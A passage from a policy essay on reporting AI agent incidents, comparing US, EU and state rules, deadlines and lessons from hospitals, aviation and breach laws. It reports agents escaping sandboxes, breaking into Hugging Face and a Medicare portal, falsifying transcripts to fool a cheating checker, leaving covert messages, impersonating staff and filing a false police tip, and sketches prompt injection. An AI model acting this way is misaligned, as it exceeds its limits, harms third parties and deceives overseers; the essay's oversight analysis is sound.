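Re-running the incident is more promising. If the operator has kept the complete inputs, the settings and the exact model version, investigators could give Q-1 the same price page 100 times. Suppose it omits the detail about dozens in 40 of those runs, but in only 2 of another 100 where the page puts "sold by the dozen" next to the price. The investigators would have found a cause that the vendor and the mill could both address, though they still wouldn't know what the model was "thinking". This works only while the model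 is available, so developers would need to keep old versions for as long as investigators might want them.

Logs of human approvals have the same weakness. An approval shows that someone used a particular account to click a button, but not whether the clerk with 72 seconds for each payment understood what the payment was for. The time between the request and the click is worth recording because an approval after two seconds probably didn't involve a real review.

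The missing reasons matter more for some questions than for others. The mill can argue that the hotel chain was careless because G-1 had no spending limit, regardless of why G-1 acted as it did. In MJ Rathbun's case, a complete log could have shown whether the operator ordered or approved the attack, but probably not why an agent meant to fix bugs accused a volunteer of prejudice.

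## Which events must be reported and how soon

A good log of the towel order would settle most of the dispute between the hotel chain and the linen mill, but no law requires the chain to tell anyone that its agent made a mistake. Most existing and proposed reporting rules apply to the companies that train the largest models. Some of these rules cover few events less serious than death or injury, while others require a report whenever an agent breaks out of its limits.

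### Control incidents and near misses

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has the broadest definition. It defines a control incident as a significant uninstructed action that compromises an operator's limits, including implicit ones. The action counts whether it happens during development, testing or ordinary use, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

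The guidance distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system, from control incidents, which an AI system causes. The breach of Hugging Face was both, but an agent can also cause a control incident by moving a machine, contacting strangers or spending money without authorisation. The control incident category suits agents better than ordinary breach rules, which would probably not cover the visa applications or the false police tip.

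An expensive mistake is not necessarily a control incident. The purchasing agent ordered twelve times too many towels, but it had permission to buy linen and no spending limit. If an investigator decided that it broke an implicit limit because the hotel chain obviously didn't want 57,600 towels, almost any bad mistake would count as a loss of control. A rule for operators would therefore need a separate test for large losses.

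The guidance is voluntary and may also apply to organisations that only deploy agents. Its last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It advises companies to set their own criteria for scoring severity and leaves further work on scoring for later. For now, two companies could rate the same escape quite differently.

The NSA (2026) described control incidents more narrowly in its press release, as actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". When OpenAI's agents built a message board inside the company, this arguably had no such impact yet. The board already counted as a control incident under the full definition, because the agents had bypassed the barriers meant to keep them apart.

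### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An AI system must directly or indirectly lead to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The EU's code of practice for these models, which developers can choose to sign, sets specific deadlines. The first report is due within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer must then send updates at least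 every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

A company has more time to report a death than a data breach. A breach can spread while the company is still investigating, and it may take longer to work out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

Cybersecurity breaches are in the code but not in the Act's list of harms. The Commission has said that serious incidents include them, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding.

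The Act also requires deployers, the EU's nearest equivalent to operators, to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. A deployer that identifies one must immediately tell the system's provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this duty will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

### Critical safety incidents in three US states

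California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

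A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that these laws use essentially the same definition but shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

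The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much broader than the final law. It also covered a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls, even if no one was hurt, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The state dropped this wording when it aligned the law with California's. Under the earlier version, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable.

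### The White House demand and other federal rules

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) Their statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, calls notification "not optional". But it does not define an incident, and Curi and colleagues note that it leaves penalties and enforcement unclear.

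The task force has not yet settled the details. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which AI laboratories warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards) and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

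Without a new law, the demand has little legal basis. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that has not yet caused concrete harm. Federal securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people after breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information. Neither requirement would have covered the false police tip.

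A broader federal duty to report cybersecurity incidents is late. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies that run essential services to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The final rule was expected in September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), but Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that it was still waiting for White House review in November.

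Under CIRCIA, the victim of an attack reports it. This helps with agent incidents because the victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did. But a victim cannot report an attack it has not noticed, and Services Australia apparently did not know about the intrusion into its Medicare portal until OpenAI's email.

*AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) describes proposed national rules in Australia that could require AI companies to report "rogue AI" incidents. The proposal was public by 18 September, a day before the prime minister's office learned of the Medicare breach, which suggests that the breach did not prompt it.

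| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House statement | All AI companies | The government, those affected and the public | Immediately | Demand with no stated penalty |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | AI Office | Without undue delay | Binding |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary |
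| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployers | Provider, then importer or distributor and authorities | Immediately | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
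| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Binding from the start of 2027 |
| Securities rules | Public companies | Investors | 4 business days after finding the incident material | Binding |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure companies | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | Awaiting final rule |

The hotel chain, the plumbing firm and MJ Rathbun's operator would have almost nothing to report under any of these. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the findings of a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among matters that still need clarifying.

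### Applying the definitions to 2026

This table applies the three main definitions to the year's incidents, even where a rule was not in force or did not cover the company involved. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports the 53 cases in the last row, in which OpenAI's agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms.

| Incident | US guidance: control incident | EU: serious incident | State laws: critical safety incident |
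|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib attack | Yes, if nobody ordered the post | Unlikely | No |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Disputed | Probably not |
| Gemini and the three companies | Probably | Arguable | No |
| Visa applications | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| False police tip | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Users' images | Probably | Possibly, if it broke data protection law | No |

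California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below their threshold, and the wording of SB 53 helps explain why. Nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the part of the definition about deception could apply.

The deception clause arguably applied. Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts because they expected OpenAI's scoring program to check for cheating. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to elicit deception, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. But a scoring program is not obviously part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", and the falsification was small in scale. The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

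OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Commentators disagree on whether OpenAI had to report it. Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition of a reportable incident arguably excludes the attack because it caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure, rights infringement or serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

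The code of practice provides the clearest argument for a duty to report, because it includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and the attackers here were OpenAI's own agents. But a voluntary code cannot expand the Act's definition, so a developer that had not signed it could rely on the Act's narrower list. The regulator might then argue that the agents infringed data protection rights by collecting users' login details.

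The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the Hugging Face breach, was already on sale. If only OpenAI's unreleased research model had been involved, the company would have had a good argument that the Act did not apply. The duty to report an identical breach to public authorities should not depend on which models the company was testing.

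### Whether someone must be harmed first

A rule that requires reports only after harm has occurred is relatively easy to apply. A company can usually tell whether someone was injured or a power station shut down, and a regulator gets few enough reports to read them all. The rule is also arguably fairer, since the law does not usually make people report every dangerous thing they almost did.

The drawback is that luck can affect whether a failure must be reported. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal found spending statistics. If the server had held patients' records, the agent's behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring would have been just as bad, but the result would have been much worse. Regulators who hear only about cases like the second lose the chance to prevent them.

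The Hugging Face incident is the best example of what early reports could achieve. In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. These were control incidents under the federal definition, even though no one outside OpenAI had been harmed. Under a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report them by 3 June at the latest, at least 38 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The report might not have helped, since OpenAI's own staff did not understand what they had seen, but writing it would have required someone to explain how agents in sealed sandboxes were leaving each other messages.

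*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes another definition of an incident that does not require harm to have occurred. Before publicly deploying a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the system was safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would be an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response and investigate the cause.

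If a developer claims that agents in its tests cannot reach the internet, an agent reaching it would be an incident, even if the agent only read a weather forecast. What counts as an incident also varies by system, because a claim about biological weapons may matter for one model but not for another.

But a developer could reduce its reporting by making fewer or vaguer claims. "Our agents are well contained" would be harder to disprove than "our agents have no route to the internet", so a regulator would have to approve the wording. Also, under the proposal, a developer would produce the case before public deployment, so a research model that never leaves the company might not have one.

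Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would impose a broader duty, requiring AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor described it as a way to catch problems early and sound the alarm.

### Mistakes, orders and attacks by outsiders

Google says Gemini mistook the scope of its test, whereas many of the agents at Hugging Face broke limits they had recognised. This difference matters when engineers decide what to fix, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to report, because an agent's written reasoning can be misleading and all the companies suffered an intrusion. The federal guidance sensibly focuses on what the agent did and what its operator had instructed rather than what the agent believed.

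Actions the operator instructed are still not control incidents, which leaves a gap, because deliberately attacking someone is worse than failing to supervise an agent. Shambaugh put the probability that MJ Rathbun's operator had directed or approved the attack at 20%, and if that happened, the post was not a control incident. An operator who did this would be unlikely to report it anyway. A duty to report such actions would matter more inside a company, where the employee who files reports may not be the one who gave the order.

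The guidance also excludes actions directed by an attacker. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Suppose the plumbing firm's agent opens an invoice with hidden instructions to send $9,000 to a stranger's account, and it makes the payment. An attacker directed that action, so under the guidance the injection would not count as the main cause of a control incident.

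Excluding attacks makes some sense. The agent did not depart from instructions on its own, and part of the remedy is to catch a criminal. Cybersecurity rules may already cover the event. Including attacks would also mix two kinds of data, making it harder to see whether agents themselves were becoming less reliable.

For the plumbing firm, though, the exclusion would be confusing. On the first day, the firm knows only that $9,000 has gone to the wrong place. Finding out whether the cause was hidden text, a software bug or the model's own mistake could take weeks and require the vendor's log. If the duty to report depended on the cause, the firm would have a reason to delay. The firm should report the payment promptly and add the cause later. A regulator could still separate attacks from other failures in its statistics.

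If the White House system collects jailbreaks as planned, it will also include events caused by outsiders. The NSA's press release also suggests including such events, because a payment triggered by a hidden instruction is outside the user's intent.

### Failures during tests

Most of the year's best-known incidents began in companies' own tests or training runs. Merken and Scarcella note that a company may not have to disclose alarming behaviour it sees only in testing, as long as no data leaks, no consumers are hurt, investors are unaffected and no industry-specific rule applies.

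Companies have good reasons to want their tests exempt from reporting requirements. Tests are meant to find failures before customers do, and a company that had to report every failure might choose easier tests. If OpenAI had to report to the government every time an agent broke into a practice target, it would be reporting tests that had worked as intended.

The federal guidance covers evaluations, but it does not require a report when an agent breaks into a practice target, because the agent is following instructions. The break-in becomes a control incident when the agent breaches the limits of the test itself. SB 53 addresses a similar problem by excluding deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

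A rule for operators could use the same boundary. Operators would not have to report an agent that fails a test inside a sealed environment, but they would have to report one that gets out of that environment, disables its monitoring or affects a real person. The rule would have covered the visa applications, where the test was supposed to use a practice form, and the internal message board at OpenAI. It also wouldn't punish a company for testing its agents hard, as long as the containment held.

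If an outside laboratory and the developer both had a duty to report, each might assume the other had done it. The operator of record should therefore file the report, and the developer should have to supply what it knows about the model. In the Gemini case, Irregular would have been responsible for filing.

### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline can run from the event, from its detection or from the moment the company confirms what happened, and the starting point can affect when a report is due more than the number of hours allowed.

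Counting the reporting deadline from the event would be strict but impractical, because a company cannot report an intrusion it doesn't know about. A 72-hour deadline for the Medicare intrusion would have expired on 22 June, but OpenAI's security team may not have found the intrusion until August. The law could still punish a company separately for poor monitoring.

If the reporting deadline runs from confirmation, a company can delay its report, because it decides when it is sure and has reasons not to hurry. Under such a rule, OpenAI's decision to finish its internal investigation before telling Australia might have been legal. The securities rule has a similar weakness because its four business days start only when the company determines that an incident is material, though the company must make that determination without unreasonable delay.

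Starting the reporting clock at detection is better, but the rule has to define detection. A monitoring system may raise thousands of false alarms, and a company can't treat each one as an incident. The EU code of practice starts the clock when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face breach, five days after its staff found the stolen login details. New York's 2025 bill was even more useful because it also started the clock when a developer learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

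The "reasonable belief" test would make it risky to ignore evidence. An official could fairly ask why the alert on 27 June and the takeover of OpenAI's shared software service, which staff found on 5 July, did not give the company a reasonable belief by that date that an incident had occurred. The company could not answer that nobody had confirmed the incident.

The next table compares two common deadlines with the time companies took to tell affected parties. In the visa case, Curi and colleagues report that Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October. The model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, so nobody at the company appears to have noticed the first before the others followed.

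| Incident | Days from company's awareness to telling those affected | Within 72 hours? | Within 15 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | At least 29 | No | No |
| Visa applications | 8–17 | No | Probably |
| False police tip | 1–19 | Possibly | Probably |

California's 15-day deadline would have sped up only the Medicare notice, which came at least 14 days past that deadline. The 72-hour limit would have sped up both the Medicare and visa notices.

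Short deadlines can produce bad reports. In the first 72 hours, a company may not know which model was involved or what it took, and its lawyers will want to leave out anything uncertain. The EU code handles this well by expecting an incomplete first report followed by updates. For most agent incidents, the first notice could be a few lines with the time, the systems affected, whether the agent is still running and someone to call. The company could add the remaining details later from the log.

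### Who hears first

A company could meet every deadline in California's SB 53 without telling the victim of an incident. If the law had covered the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI would have reported it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California exempts such reports from its public records law, so Services Australia still would not have known that its website had a weakness.

The victim usually needs to know first because it can act on the information by replacing stolen passwords, canceling a payment or, in the case of the Philadelphia police, no longer investigating a false lead. A government agency can warn other targets and notice that several companies have had the same problem, but it can rarely fix the victim's system. The White House asked Anthropic for immediate transparency to "the entities involved and the public".

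Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues for tying cyber reporting duties to public policy purposes. The same approach suits AI agents, because a single form with a single deadline would work badly for both limiting damage and improving safety across the industry. A notice meant to limit damage should go to the victim within hours and need not explain the cause, while a detailed account after two months is more useful for improving safety than a guess on the first day.

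For a high-impact agent, the operator of record could have 24 hours to tell anyone affected and 72 hours to tell the regulator, both counted from when it reasonably believes a reportable event has happened. A reportable event might be an action outside the agent's permissions that affected a third party, or a loss above some fixed amount. A $50,000 threshold would cover the towel order but not a duplicate order for printer paper. The plumbing firm could send the first notice by email but would need its vendor's help with anything longer, so the vendor should have to provide the relevant parts of the log in time.

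Public disclosure could usually come last, because publishing the details of a weakness before the victim has fixed it would help the next attacker. But the delay needs a limit, or it could last as long as Google's silence about Gemini.

### Near misses and too many reports

Companies can learn from near misses without anyone getting hurt. Near misses are also much more common than accidents, so patterns show up sooner. If five companies each see one agent searching for the key used to sign its log, each may treat it as minor. Someone who sees all five reports might recognise a problem with a tool that all five companies use.

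The number of such events could be very large. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026. Mawson reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded only 30 incidents since 2022. These figures measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that a public database records a tiny part of what happens inside companies.

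Suppose ten developers each run a million agent sessions a day, and one session in 100,000 produces a near miss. That makes 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. If an official spends four hours on each, the agency would need about 81 full-time staff to read them. An urgent report about stolen passwords might also wait behind 300 reports about agents that tried to open the wrong folder.

The definition of a near miss makes this worse if companies apply it literally. When a payment service refuses an agent's order because it exceeds a limit, the control has worked as intended. Counting every such refusal would make many ordinary permission checks near misses. A better rule would include only events in which a planned safeguard failed and something else, such as a second safeguard or luck, prevented the harm. One example would be an agent escaping its sandbox but causing no harm because the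 outside network was down.

Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes the national security proposal as a middle way between "missed threats and unnecessary alarms". It draws a comparison with a company's cybersecurity, where a narrow definition of an incident misses attacks, a wide one wastes the security team's time, and a complicated one gives attackers longer to do damage while the team works out whether the event qualifies. The last danger is easy to forget when drafting a law. Each exception for tests, attackers or minor losses may be sensible, but together they could take an operator's lawyer a week to work through before anyone reports the event.

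Another way to reduce the load is to leave near misses out of formal incident reporting. Slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the May workshop, distinguish formal incident reports to a designated authority from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Near misses fit better in that exchange. Developers could count them by type each quarter and write up the few they learned from, while an event that harmed an outsider would still need its own prompt report.

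Software could sort the reports too, but this carries some risk. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models in their test environments because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson notes that the federal guidance warns against depending solely on AI for this. A regulator with 36,500 reports would also be tempted to rely on AI, and a model that misjudged a warning inside a company might well misjudge it again at the agency. People should read at least every report of harm and a random sample of the rest.

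Small operators should not have to report near misses. If a bank refuses a payment attempted by a plumbing firm's agent, the firm would learn more from fixing the agent's permissions than from describing the payment in a report. The agent's vendor is better placed to notice a pattern because it sees the same failure across all its customers.

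## Whether operators will report and whether reporting reduces harm

A vendor that sees the same failure across its customers may not report it, because a report can bring lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. A 72-hour reporting deadline affects only companies that expect hiding a failure to hurt them more than reporting it.

### When reporting pays

Suppose reporting an incident costs an operator an amount c, which includes compensation, fines, lost customers and staff time. If the operator conceals the incident, someone discovers it with probability d. The operator then bears c anyway, plus a penalty p for the concealment. The expected cost of concealment is d(c + p), so reporting pays when c is no more than that. Rearranged, the condition is:

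p ≥ c(1 − d)/d

The table works this out for some invented figures.

| Cost of reporting (c) | Chance of discovery (d) | Smallest penalty that makes reporting pay (p) |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 10% | $18 million |
| $0.5 million, with a safe harbour | 10% | $4.5 million |
| $2 million | 50% | $2 million |

A safe harbour is a rule that limits the penalties an operator faces after reporting promptly and in good faith, or the legal use of its report. The second row is based on the assumption that this protection lowers the cost of the incident even for an operator that hides it. If an operator that hides the incident loses the protection and bears the full $2 million when caught, a penalty of $3 million is enough.

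In this example, better detection lowers the necessary penalty more than the safe harbour does, without taking anything away from victims. This strongly supports combining the three duties, because a named operator and an independent log both make concealment easier to discover.

The chance of discovery varied widely in 2026. In October, Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They attempted a database attack and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they twice got back to the live one.

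No rule required a report, but both organisations published accounts on the same day. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this to the certainty that the other side would publish. With d close to 1, the formula requires almost no penalty. Neely concedes that two reports are weak support for a theory and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was near the other extreme, because the police were unlikely to discover that a model had written it. Anthropic disclosed it anyway, so the formula must omit some reason to report. A company may value a reputation for candour, or fear that an employee will disclose the incident.

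The formula also assumes that the operator knows about the incident. An operator may prefer not to look for incidents if each one it finds costs $2 million to report. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. An essay from the AI Incident Database raises a similar worry about product liability, though it adds that many companies collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes under other names. The law should therefore require logs and monitoring separately from reporting, so that an operator gains nothing by staying ignorant.

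For a small operator, the main burden may be the time it takes to report. Suppose reporting would cost the plumbing firm $3,000 in legal fees and the owner's lost working hours, and the firm has a 5% chance of being discovered if it doesn't report. The penalty would have to be $57,000 for reporting to make financial sense. A standard form that cut the cost of reporting to $300 would lower that penalty to $5,700. Matias and Zhang, who think New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, also recommend making reports cheaper to file.

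### What hospitals fail to record

The best measurements of how much a reporting system misses come from hospitals, because government reviewers have identified cases of harm separately and then checked whether the hospitals recorded them. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the US health department's Office of Inspector General, did this for Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 and estimated that the hospitals' systems captured 14% of harm events.

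According to HealthExec's *OIG: Only 14% of patient harm events are reported*, 61% of the events went unreported because staff did not consider them reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. Staff reported only two of the 18 most serious events, those that caused permanent disability or death.

The inspectors repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 299 of the 770 patients had suffered harm, and that 154 hospitals answered surveys about 266 of the events. The hospitals had missed 49% of these, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. The second study also counted events that hospitals had captured in other surveillance systems, so its much lower miss rate is not directly comparable with the 2012 result.

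HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* again found that staff often did not regard an event as harm, largely because hospitals defined harm narrowly. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and even fewer led to safety improvements. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that 15 of 94 captured events had to be reported to outside authorities, and hospitals had reported five of them.

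These studies suggest that larger penalties would recover only some of the missing reports about agents. A nurse who doesn't recognise an event as reportable is not weighing c against d. Similarly, OpenAI's staff saw an agent using a message board in late May and did not grasp what it meant. A short list of reportable events, and software that flags them in the log, would help more than larger penalties.

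Agents may be easier to monitor than hospital wards because software can search every tool action. But hospitals have decades of experience deciding what counts as harm, and agent operators have almost none.

A regulator could copy the inspectors' method by drawing a random sample of operators' logs, counting the reportable events and checking how many the operators had reported. If it found 40 events in the sample and had reports of 10, it would know that operators were missing or hiding about three-quarters of such events, though not why. The checks would also catch some concealment directly, which would raise d for everyone else.

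### Why pilots report their own mistakes

US pilots and other aviation workers voluntarily report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, gave the job of running the system to NASA, which cannot punish a pilot or an airline. NASA removes identifying details, and, with certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement.

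The FAA can still act on a violation it learns about from another source, but it generally waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can file a report in a few minutes and will usually avoid a penalty if the FAA finds out, so c in the formula is close to zero or even negative.

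The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is good evidence that people will report in large numbers when they trust the recipient and gain something from it. The reports also revealed hazards that no other source had identified. It is much harder to say how many accidents they prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. Pilots also have a motive that a software company lacks, since they may be on board the next time something goes wrong.

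A similar programme for American railways, also confidential and run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 railway companies, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because developers compete fiercely, guard technical information and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

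Bird strikes are a more encouraging case. One study estimated that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. It probably helps that people are rarely blamed for these collisions. The FAA also receives reports from several kinds of witness. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% filed by others. Agent incidents often have several witnesses too, such as a vendor, a payment service and a victim, so a reporting system should accept reports from all of them.

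### Whether breach-notification laws reduced identity theft

Data-breach notification laws provide the best evidence that a duty to report can reduce harm. US states adopted them at different times between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. The result is rather fragile, because an early draft, quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*, found no statistically significant effect, even after accounting for income, urbanisation and the strictness of each law.

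Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* studied complaints since 2000 using staggered adoption synthetic control. This method compares each state that adopted a notification law with a weighted mix of states that had not yet adopted one, chosen to match the adopting state's earlier record. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after adoption.

Wei and Heim report that Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to the state attorney general reduced complaints by 10.1% on average. They suggest that such laws may deter unsafe practices. Kesari also found that companies used an exemption in some laws for breaches of encrypted data even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints fell by 13.1%.

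These are large effects. Romanosky and colleagues estimated that no more than 35% of known identity thefts in 2005 came from corporate breaches. If that share still held, breach-related complaints would have to fall by about 29% to reduce all complaints by 10.1%. That is possible, but it would be surprising for a reporting rule. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether these laws work "far from settled".

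The evidence from data breaches applies only loosely to agents. A stolen database is a familiar kind of event, and its victims can protect themselves by freezing their credit or changing a password, while someone whose reputation an agent has attacked has no such remedy. Kesari's result supports sending reports to an authority that can act on them. It also suggests caution about exemptions, because an exemption for tests could be as easy to exploit as the one for encrypted data.

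The state laws on frontier models will not allow a similar comparison, because the same few developers operate in every state. A reporting duty on operators could allow one if a state imposed it on businesses such as hotel chains and plumbing firms a year or two before its neighbours did.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

Automated vehicles resemble AI agents in that their software acts in public on a company's behalf. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The reports describe individual crashes but do not include total miles driven. Ten crashes in a million miles would be much worse than ten in 50 million. A company with better sensors may also report more crashes because it detects more of them.

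The crash reports therefore cannot show by themselves that reporting has made automated vehicles safer. Agent reports would have the same weakness unless operators also reported how many sessions or payments their agents completed. A vendor could probably produce those totals automatically.

Operators may also leave important facts out of the reports they file. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later paid $1.5 million to settle with the regulator, but California's earlier suspension of its permit to run driverless cars probably hurt the company more.

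The required report was filed on time but left out the worst part of the incident. Video from the car showed what had happened, and an independent log could do the same for an AI agent.

Vague reporting rules make evasion easier. Wei and Heim describe an older dispute over which documents about safety defects carmakers had to give NHTSA. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, sent confusing answers or insisted that a problem was unrelated to safety. One later recalled cars for the problem NHTSA had identified.

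### Systems for learning and systems for blame

A reporting system can help an industry learn from its failures or hold someone responsible for them. Wei and Heim find that few systems do both, because the two aims usually favour opposite designs. The table simplifies their comparison.

| Design choice | For learning | For accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Usually an agency that cannot punish, such as NASA | Usually a regulator |
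| Duty to report | Mostly voluntary | Mostly mandatory |
| Events covered | Near misses and flaws as well as harm | Mainly death, serious injury and other severe harm |
| Reporter's identity | Often confidential or removed | Usually known to the regulator |
| What follows | Analysis and shared lessons | Audits, corrective orders or penalties |

An engineer whose report might get a colleague fined will not volunteer much. But a regulator cannot follow up on a report if it doesn't know who sent it. Wei and Heim suggest that governments that want both candid reports and the ability to follow up on them may need separate systems.

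Separate reporting systems can multiply quickly. By one count, 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. By contrast, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point, then sends each to the right agency. Operators of AI agents could likewise have a single form for reporting events that harmed someone.

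Reports of near misses should go to a separate body, preferably one that cannot fine the sender. NIST would be a natural choice in the United States because it writes standards and does not enforce them. If its staff shared identifiable reports with prosecutors, companies would soon stop sending them.

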